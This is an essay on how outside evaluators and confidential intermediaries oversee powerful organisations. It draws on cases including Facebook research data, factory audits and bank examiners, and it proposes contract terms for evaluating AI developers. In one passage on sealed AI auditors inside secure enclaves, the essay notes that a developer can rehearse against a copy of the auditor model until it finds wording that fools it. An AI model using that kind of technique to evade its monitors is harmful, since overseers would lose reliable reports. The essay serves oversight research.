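Facebook agreed to release the data only with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to published numbers so that nobody can infer what a particular person did. It had first planned to use k-anonymity, which hides each person among at least *k* similar people. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) reports that privacy specialists objected that k-anonymity gave no real guarantee. Facebook funded the paper but did not control its final text.

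Suppose *D* and *D′* are two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's records, and *M* is the procedure that turns a dataset into published numbers. *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one person's records can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Smaller values mean stronger privacy.

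Facebook added random noise with a standard deviation of 2,228 to the number of views, as Karrer, Kifer and colleagues report in *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (2022). If 1,000 French women aged 25 to 34 viewed an article in one month, Facebook might publish 2,640 or −310, because the number it adds lies between −2,228 and 2,228 about two-thirds of the time. If one of the women had not viewed the article, the true count would be 999 and the published figure would fall in much the same range, so nobody could tell from it whether she had viewed the article.

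That figure is useless on its own, but totals across many groups are more reliable because the errors partly cancel out. Across 100 groups of 1,000 readers, the true total is 100,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 22,280, or 22% of the total. Across 10,000 such groups, the standard deviation is only about 2% of the total. Researchers can therefore study broad patterns but not small communities.

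Researchers also have to leave negative reader counts in the data, even though a negative number of readers is impossible. The negative errors balance the positive ones, so replacing negative counts with zero would inflate the average. If nobody in a large set of groups had viewed an article, each group would appear to have about 889 readers on average. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that untreated noise can weaken, exaggerate or even reverse an apparent relationship. They offer methods that remove the bias but widen the margins of error. These methods work because researchers know how much noise Facebook added, whereas readers cannot calculate the effect of an AI developer's redactions.

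The guarantee was also weaker for the most active 1% of users. Facebook set the noise to protect someone at the 99th percentile of activity, who had viewed 51,914 of the addresses. For that person ε was 0.349 on the views data, so apart from the tiny allowance δ, including their records could make any result at most 1.42 times as likely.

### The missing half of Facebook's US users

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US data it had given researchers covered only about half of its American users. It had left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Facebook told researchers that the data on other countries did not seem to be affected.

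Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the problem when the dataset did not match a report Facebook had published about its most widely viewed content. Giglietto had signed the advisers' statement of December 2019, which warned that all findings depended on trust that the platforms had supplied complete and accurate data. The commission was supposed to vouch for the data, but an outside researcher with a second source caught the mistake.

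Allen, Mobius and colleagues had estimated that fake news made up 10% of clicks in the dataset in December 2018. In *Addendum to: Research note* (2022), they reported that the figure fell to 7% when the missing users were included. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so it was probably an accident.

Both figures were still well above the 2.5% in a representative sample of internet users. Facebook had included only web addresses that people shared publicly about 100 times or more, and people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links they see. Researchers knew about this cutoff from the start and could estimate its effect, but they could not correct for missing users they did not know about. Differential privacy could not correct for them either, because it adds a measured amount of noise to a count whether or not the count is right.

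### Independence by permission

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, ran a separate study of the 2020 US election with 17 outside academics. King and Persily had recommended the study's two academic leaders, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Facebook (2020) promised that the team would register its plans in advance, publish in open-access journals and experiment only on users who had consented. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment publicly.

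The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In some of the experiments, the team changed what consenting users saw, for example by showing posts in chronological order, and found no significant effect on their political attitudes. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

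Wagner, who had observed more than 500 hours of meetings, disagreed. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but described it as "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. In an interview published as *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he explained where the permission mattered:

- Meta paid for the study, although the academics took no money from it.
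- The academics never held the raw data. They could check the code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen.
- Meta could refuse work on legal or privacy grounds, and it would not let them test new features that might reduce polarisation.
- Meta steered the order of the papers. Its staff suggested starting with the experiments, which they privately expected to show the smallest effects.

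Wagner was unsure about Meta's motives. The order had a possible innocent explanation, since experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. He was similarly unsure about a dispute over data on who follows whom. Meta had refused one team's request for this data, but after a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. This limits what candour can achieve, because outsiders often don't know enough to ask the precise question.

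A later dispute concerned what the experiment had compared. Meta made 63 emergency changes to its news feed around the election, and the paper on the feed's algorithm did not report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group, whose members were using the normal feed. The experiment therefore compared the time-ordered feed with a version of Facebook's algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual, and readers could easily have concluded that the everyday algorithm was safer than it was.

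### A legal right for researchers in Europe

In February 2020, King and Persily urged regulators to protect companies that share data with academics, and even to make sharing compulsory. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, makes such sharing compulsory for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, not to the platform. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who is funding the research, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The project must also concern risks to society in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.

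The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it does not have the data or if handing them over would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. Facebook's lawyers could delay Social Science One for twenty months because nobody could overrule them. Under Article 40, the regulator can overrule a platform, and the European Commission can fine a platform that breaks the law up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

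The detailed rules also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. This should help with the problem Wagner described, since researchers can ask for network data once they know it exists. But platforms write the overviews themselves, and any dataset they leave out will be as hard to request as before.

This route to non-public data opened on 29 October 2025, so by December 2026 it was just over a year old. That is little time for a project to get through a regulator's review, any objection from the platform, the analysis and a journal's peer review. The number of requests regulators approve and the time the data then take to arrive would be better early signs of success than published papers.

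Enforcement began with a simpler duty in the same article, which requires platforms to give researchers access to publicly visible data. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this access so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. A legal right to access evidently does not make companies cooperate, but it lets researchers, like the CPT's inspectors, complain with less fear of losing that access.

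### Replacing the trusted person with a sealed computer

Social Science One asked both sides to trust a group of professors. Computer scientists have developed ways to check confidential material while relying less on anyone's discretion. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) reviews how evaluators of AI models might use them.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip. Data enter it encrypted, and even the machine's owner cannot read them while the chip processes them. The chip also issues a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, which an evaluator can compare with the fingerprint of the agreed program to detect any alteration. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep inputs private, but in early 2025 they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. A more recent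 prototype has run open language models in an enclave.

Secure multi-party computation doesn't need a special chip. Suppose three AI developers want to know how many serious incidents they had in total, without revealing their individual numbers. Developer A had 4, B had 7 and C had 1. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

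| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 4 incidents | 10 | −9 | 3 |
| B's 7 incidents | −2 | 5 | 4 |
| C's 1 incident | 6 | 3 | −8 |
| Sum that each announces | 14 | −1 | −1 |

The three sums add up to 12, the correct total, and no developer has seen another's figure. Real systems use far larger random numbers. More complicated questions need much more computing and communication, which often makes the method impractical for large models. A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a developer prove a statement about hidden data, such as that a model passed a certain test, without revealing the data. Tlaie and Farrell say it is unclear whether such proofs can scale to the largest language models.

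These methods need an exact question, but many audit questions require judgement. The prototype handles these by running an AI model inside an enclave as a sealed auditor. The developer and the evaluator first agree on the instructions, the model and the form of the answer, and both sign them. The developer's encrypted records then go into the enclave, and only the agreed answer comes out, such as a weekly yes or no on whether the company trained a model on its own written reasoning. A year of such answers would reveal 52 bits of information, however much the auditor had read.

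The sealed auditor can still be wrong. The developer can practise on an identical copy of the auditor's model until it finds wording that fools the auditor. The designers propose an appeals process for false alarms, in which a developer submits further evidence to the same auditor. Researchers have also extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring things such as a chip's timing.

| Method | What it hides | What it proves |
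|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The data, from the machine's owner and the other party | That the agreed program ran on the data it received |
| Multi-party computation | Each participant's input | That the total follows from the inputs, if everyone follows the procedure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The data behind a statement | That the statement is true of those data |
| Sealed AI auditor | Everything except the agreed answer | That the agreed model gave that answer, but not that the answer is right |

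None of these techniques proves that the inputs were complete. If developer C had 5 incidents and entered 1, the total would be wrong even though the arithmetic was correct. An enclave would have analysed Facebook's data correctly with half the American users still missing. Cryptography can establish what happened to the data after someone submitted them, but checking whether anything was left out requires evidence from outside the computer. Similarly, a digital fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a model since the developer handed it over, but not that the developer uses that model or has no others.

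Connecting the sealed auditor directly to a developer's data centre would make tampering harder than letting the company choose which files to submit, but the auditor would still miss an undisclosed second data centre. The prototype's designers therefore want a human evaluator, given broad access, to decide which questions to ask and to return regularly to check that the auditor is still connected to the systems the company actually uses. Like Giglietto, the evaluator could also compare the records with a source compiled for another purpose, such as electricity bills or chip purchases.

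## How the cases compare, and what carries over to AI developers

The nine cases differ more in what happens after the intermediary finds a problem than in how much it sees. Most of the intermediaries get deep access, but few can make anyone act on a warning.

| Case | What it may see | Who receives the findings | Who can block or cut them | When it may break its silence | Backstop | Best evidence of benefit and of harm |
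|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 to May 2026 | Unreleased models, unredacted reports, answers from staff | The company, then the public | The company: at first everything, later only its own non-public facts | No published rule | None | Benefit: Anthropic corrected its account of its training. Harm: companies could leave unseen |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, late 2026 | Internal tools, records and staff, within agreed limits | The company and the public | The company may redact but not veto | May say that evidence is missing | None that must act on their findings | Benefit: METR revealed how close Anthropic's private estimate was to two. Harm: Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |
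| Red Cross | Prisons, with private interviews and repeat visits | The detaining authority | The Red Cross decides | Four published conditions, but no duty to speak | Other governments; courts, without Red Cross testimony | Benefit: ill-treatment fell at Camp Cropper. Harm: abuse continued at Abu Ghraib after private warnings |
| Torture-prevention committees | Any place of detention | The government, and the public if it agrees | The government, unless it accepts automatic publication | When a state refuses to cooperate or improve | Human rights courts, in separate cases | Benefit: torture fell in Turkey, with EU pressure. Harm: Russia keeps 23 reports secret |
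| Ombuds offices and the World Bank Group's CAO | What visitors tell them; for CAO, the lender's decisions too | Managers, without names; CAO also publishes investigations | The visitor; at CAO, the board can reject findings | Consent or imminent serious harm | Courts; the bank's president or boards | Benefit: an audit halted palm oil investments. Harm: only 13% of the projects CAO monitored had a satisfactory remedy |
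| NASA's reporting system | Voluntary reports | The public, without names | Nobody outside NASA | Crimes and accidents go to the authorities | The FAA | Benefit: alerts led to documented repairs. Harm: warnings went unheeded before the 2025 collision |
| INPO | Nuclear plants, records and staff | The owner; ratings also go to other chief executives | INPO and its members | No published rule | The NRC and an insurer | Benefit: it helped to remove a failing company's leaders. Harm: two years of private warnings had failed first |
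| Bank examiners | All of a bank's affairs | The bank and other regulators | The regulator | It must publish formal orders | The regulator itself | Benefit: examiners found liquidity faults at Silicon Valley Bank 16 months before it failed. Harm: 31 findings were still open when it did |
| Social Science One | All the data needed for core members, chosen datasets for others | The public, through research papers | Facebook could limit data and topics, but not papers | A duty to say if Facebook withheld data | None at the time | Benefit: academics published without approval. Harm: 20 months of delay, and half the US users missing |

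### Access, escalation, backstops and loyalty

Inspectors with a legal right of entry can criticise more freely. The CPT kept visiting Russia after publicly condemning it, whereas METR has to consider whether companies will invite it back. But a right of entry depends on the state honouring it, as the Red Cross found in Israel. Nor does a legal right make inspectors bold, as the recordings from the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs suggest. INPO is a private body, yet a nuclear plant that refused it would struggle to get insurance. The consequences of refusing entry therefore matter more than whether inspectors have a legal right to it. A statute, an insurer or a large customer can make those consequences more serious.

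Escalation rules have a mixed record, partly because the people who can use them wait to do so, as the Red Cross did in Myanmar and the examiners did at Silicon Valley Bank. A warning need not be public if it reaches someone with power over the managers, as INPO's letter to a director of Philadelphia Electric did. A rule tied to dates should be used sooner than one that leaves the timing to a cautious committee.

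Private warnings have usually needed an outside body with the power to compel action, as INPO's did at Peach Bottom. The Red Cross's allegations about Camp Cropper are an exception, because no outside body could have compelled the US-led coalition to act on them. A body with that power can also fail, as the FAA did before the Washington collision. An evaluator needs the support of a body that has strong powers and must reply to its warnings.

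Although INPO serves the industry it inspects, it was blunter about Peach Bottom than the regulator was, probably because an accident at any plant would have hurt all its members. An intermediary loyal to the people at risk may still face hard choices, because helping one group may endanger another, as the Red Cross feared in October 1942. Loyalty seems most dangerous when it is owed to a single client who commissions the report and controls who reads it.

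### Factory audits that belonged to the client

Clothing brands buy from factories they do not own, and since the 1990s many have relied on private "social audits" to check conditions there. *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019), a report for the labour rights network Clean Clothes Campaign, says that auditors share their findings only with the brand or factory that commissioned the work, so the workers do not see them.

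On 20 August 2012 the Italian firm RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a labour standard that requires a safe workplace. The date comes from *Q & A* (2012) by Social Accountability International, the organisation behind the standard. RINA had not visited the factory and relied on a subcontractor that inspected it in June and July. On 11 September the factory burned down and more than 250 people died. It had no fire alarms, and the exits on the second floor were permanently locked, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. Survivors said they had to lie to auditors or face dismissal.

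In a defence published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, RINA said the factory had met the standard when audited and that conditions had changed in the two months before the fire. The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, said independent auditors had visited four times, until no fire safety findings remained (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*). When labour groups asked for the audit reports, the certification bodies cited confidentiality, so outsiders could not compare RINA's account with what the auditors had written.

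In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,130 people. A few months earlier the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories inside and described the construction quality as good, according to *More for show than safety* by the legal advocacy group ECCHR, which later filed a complaint against the company. Structural safety was outside the audit's scope, and Kelly and colleagues write that builders were adding illegal floors at the time. A client could easily have taken a check on one tenant's working conditions as assurance about the whole building, which is the kind of abstraction error that worries Brundage and colleagues.

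The weakness went beyond two bad audits. In Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), auditors describe clients asking them to delete findings, or to pass on the serious ones orally or in separate emails. The report also cites an analysis of 16,795 audits that found fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. When the auditing firm ELEVATE surveyed workers in Bangladesh, 30% said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. Its audits there recorded inhumane treatment of any kind in 0.18% of cases. The two figures count different things, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless the audits missed most of the abuse.

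Confidentiality produced little candour here because it protected the client rather than the workers, who had the most to tell and risked their jobs by talking.

### Publication and binding enforcement

After Rana Plaza, more than 200 brands signed a legally binding agreement with trade unions, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Its engineers worked for the Accord, not for the brands or factory owners (ISHN, *Bangladesh blowback hopes for improved garment factory safety*). A factory got two weeks' notice, the engineers inspected it and discussed repairs with the owner, and the Accord published the report six weeks after the inspection (Claims Journal, *Inspections on Track for 1,500 Bangladesh Factories*, 2014).

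A factory that refused to make repairs lost the right to sell to any of the brands. By 2018 this had happened to 96 factories, and engineers had confirmed repairs for 74% of violations (97,235 of 131,953), according to *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018). The Accord's successor, the RMG Sustainability Council, reported that factories had corrected 91% of the faults found in initial inspections by January 2023. The figure for a government programme covering other factories was 54% in October 2022.

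The Centre for Policy Dialogue's *Emerging Concerns of Occupational Safety and Health of the RMG Industry* (2023), which reports both figures, also explains why the comparison is imperfect. Factories in the government programme mostly rented their buildings, had little access to credit and sold mainly to buyers outside Europe and North America. More than half had dropped out of the programme, some because they were unsafe, which may have inflated its 54% figure.

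The reported repair rate had fallen from 91% to 81% by June 2026, when it covered 156,325 findings (RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report*, 2026). This does not show that safety declined, because the newer figure includes faults found on later visits and uses a method introduced that January. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* also gives an average of 81% for September and lets anyone look up a factory's report. But averages can hide dangerous gaps. Only about a quarter of the monitored factories had fixed every fire safety fault by February 2024, according to BenarNews' *Safety reforms in Bangladesh garment sector risk 'losing momentum'*. The Accord also left out boilers until one exploded at the Multifabs factory in 2017 (Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*).

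LSE Business Review (2019) attributes the Accord's success to its legal enforceability and the brands' combined leverage over suppliers. The repair rates alone cannot confirm this, because the Accord introduced publication, binding contracts and the trading ban at the same time.

The Cambodian case comes closer to isolating the effect of publication. Better Factories Cambodia, a programme of the UN's International Labour Organization, sends monitors unannounced to every exporting clothing factory. Until November 2006, it published each factory's name and progress after a second visit, which gave owners time to fix problems first. It then stopped naming factories for more than seven years.

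Ang, Brown and colleagues, in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, compared compliance before and after the programme stopped naming factories. While it named them, average compliance rose from 82.5% on the first visit to 84.8% on the second. After the naming stopped, the rise between visits was only from 88.3% to 88.4%. Factories in the later period started higher and so had less room to improve, but the slowdown persisted in analyses that allowed for differences between factories. Compliance fell at factories whose main buyer had no public commitment to social responsibility, though not to its original level. Some improvements may have paid for themselves.

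The programme began naming factories again in March 2014. It posted every factory's record on 21 critical issues, such as unlocked emergency exits, and listed the worst factories separately. *Lights On* (Robertson, 2019) found that compliance on the 21 issues improved relative to other issues. The share of factories that met all of them rose from 30% to 46%. At the factories listed as the worst, however, compliance fell relative to the rest. Robertson suggests that these factories lacked money and contact with international buyers. *Working Conditions, Transparency, and Compliance in Global Value Chains*, also by Robertson, reports that compliance improved in Jordan too after a similar programme published its assessments.

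Publication itself therefore seems to have an effect, mainly on the items people can see and on firms able to respond. A public scorecard for AI developers could likewise draw effort away from risks it leaves out. The worst performers may need money or someone with the power to stop them. Publicity can also strengthen enforcement, as it did with US bank regulators' orders.

### A calculation with invented numbers

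A simple model combines the candour and pressure hypotheses. Let *r* be the share of problems that a company reveals to the intermediary, and *f* the share of those it fixes. The share of all problems fixed is *r* × *f*. The percentages below are invented.

| Arrangement | Revealed (*r*) | Fixed once revealed (*f*) | Fixed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 80% | 40% | 32 |
| Publicity | 40% | 90% | 36 |
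| Secrecy with an escalation rule | 70% | 70% | 49 |

Publicity fixes more problems than secrecy when

*r*<sub>publicity</sub> × *f*<sub>publicity</sub> > *r*<sub>secrecy</sub> × *f*<sub>secrecy</sub>,

or, after rearranging,

*r*<sub>publicity</sub> / *r*<sub>secrecy</sub> > *f*<sub>secrecy</sub> / *f*<sub>publicity</sub>.

Here the left side is 0.50 and the right side is 0.44, so the company fixes slightly more problems under publicity than under secrecy. Publicity halves the share of problems the company reveals but more than doubles the share of those that it fixes. The totals would be equal if the company revealed 35.6% of its problems under publicity. At 35%, it would fix 31.5 problems, fewer than under secrecy. Secrecy would also lead to more fixes if the company fixed 46% of the problems it revealed in private instead of 40%, because the total would then be 36.8.

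The escalation rule fixes the most problems in the table only because the invented figures include little loss of candour. If the rule reduced disclosure to 50%, it would fix 35 problems, slightly fewer than publicity would.

Counting every problem equally can also mislead. Suppose 10 of the 100 problems are serious, and a company facing publicity reveals only minor ones. Under publicity, 36 problems still get fixed, but none of the serious ones. If the company reveals serious and minor problems at the same rate under the other two arrangements, about three serious problems get fixed under secrecy and about five under the escalation rule.

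The cases give some evidence about *f*. The assumed 90% for publicity is close to the 91% in Bangladesh, where brands could stop buying from a factory. CAO had no comparable power, and at its 13% rate of satisfactory remedies, publicity would fix only about five problems in 100.

The value of *r* is much harder to find, because it requires knowing what a company kept hidden. Around Washington's airport, radar provided a second count, which showed how few of the close passes had been reported to NASA. AI evaluators have no comparable second count, so any confident ranking of these arrangements depends on a guess about *r*, the most important number.

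### How AI development differs

Few organisations can examine the most capable models, so METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This scarcity gives METR some bargaining power, because a company that lost METR would struggle to find an equally credible replacement. But one evaluator could also miss the same problem at several companies.

More evaluators would help with that, but competition between them could favour less thorough work, as it can among factory auditors. A veteran of that industry told Human Rights Watch that an auditor who spent three days at a factory could lose business to one who charged for half a day. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. Those terms would be easier to agree on before many evaluators are competing for work.

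Unlike a CPT delegate or a bank examiner, an evaluator also depends on the developer to invite it back. This could affect which questions it asks as well as how it words its findings, and a right to publish would not help with questions it never asked.

Some redaction is reasonable because disclosure helps competitors more in AI than in most of the other fields. An AI developer's rivals could copy its research methods, whereas a prison gains nothing from another prison's secrets. But secrecy also slows the spread of safety methods, as Cotra points out.

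AI systems also change faster than the other institutions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. RINA blamed the failure of its certificate on changes over two months, and a developer could replace a model several times in the three years that an average CAO case took. Even the Accord's six weeks might be too long for a weakness in a model that millions of people use. A slow private process favours the company, because by the time a finding appears, the company can say it concerns an old model.

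Finally, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, who have no contract with the developer and no part in choosing the evaluator. Since the company would not bear all the damage, it has less reason to fix faults in private, which lowers *f* under secrecy. In Bangladesh, unions held half the seats in the Accord's governance. Their share fell to a third when factory owners joined the successor's board, which the Centre for Policy Dialogue saw as a threat to the successor's independence. Contracts between AI developers and evaluators have no counterpart to the unions. Large customers could do as the brands did and agree to stop buying from a developer that leaves a serious fault unrepaired. Governments could start by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

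### Terms for an engagement

A developer and an evaluator could put the following terms in a contract without a new law. The deadlines are suggestions, since no case establishes the right number of days.

1. Both sides name the evaluator, the scope and a publication date before work begins, and the evaluator announces any early end. This would close the silent exit in METR's four-company assessment. Some companies might then refuse to start, leaving the public with no assessment at all.

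2. The evaluator may request any record relevant to the risk, and it publishes the number of refusals. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's limits excluded the question of whether it had missed earlier warnings. The main objection is security, because wider access gives a thief or a careless employee more to leak.

3. The evaluator chooses which staff to interview, no manager attends, and the company promises not to retaliate. The Red Cross insists on private interviews for the same reason. In a small research team, however, colleagues could guess who had talked, and a court could still order the evaluator to reveal it.

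4. The company hears about each fault in private and has 30 days to fix it, or seven if it is urgent. The evaluator then publishes whether the company has done so, leaving out hazardous details. The Accord worked to a fixed date, while Silicon Valley Bank's examiners let urgent findings drift. But some faults take longer to fix than to exploit, and even a vague notice could tell attackers where to look.

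5. The company may redact only trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. The evaluator states whether it agrees with each cut, and an arbitrator settles disputes within two weeks. Anthropic's much broader right in November 2026 shows why the list must be short. Against this, nobody can take back a trade secret after publication, and an arbitrator may misjudge what a rival could do with it.

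6. The evaluator must warn the public if the company withholds agreed access, misses the deadline for a serious fault or misleads people about a danger. The company gets five days to respond first. The CPT's treaty supplies the triggers and the right of reply, and Social Science One supplies the duty to speak. Managers may tell such an evaluator less, which is the most serious objection to any of these terms. With the invented figures above, the rule does better than publicity only while the company reveals more than 51% of its problems.

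7. The full report goes to the board and to a named regulator, and the evaluator reports any imminent danger to that regulator at once. Peach Bottom is the precedent, because INPO needed the NRC there. A regulator may still do nothing, as the FAA did, and a US federal agency could keep the report secret as confidential commercial information.

8. A pooled fund pays the evaluator under a two-year contract. If the company ends the contract early, the evaluator may still publish what it has already found. Supplier-paid factory audits are the reason for the first part, and Russia's 23 unpublished reports are the reason for the second. A fixed term would protect a poor evaluator as well as a good one, though, and a company that wanted either of them gone could simply answer its questions slowly.

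9. Every conclusion names the model versions it covers and the changes that would make it lapse. Ali Enterprises still held a valid certificate when it burned down. The difficulty is that developers change their models so often that many conclusions might lapse within weeks, and there are too few evaluators to keep renewing them.
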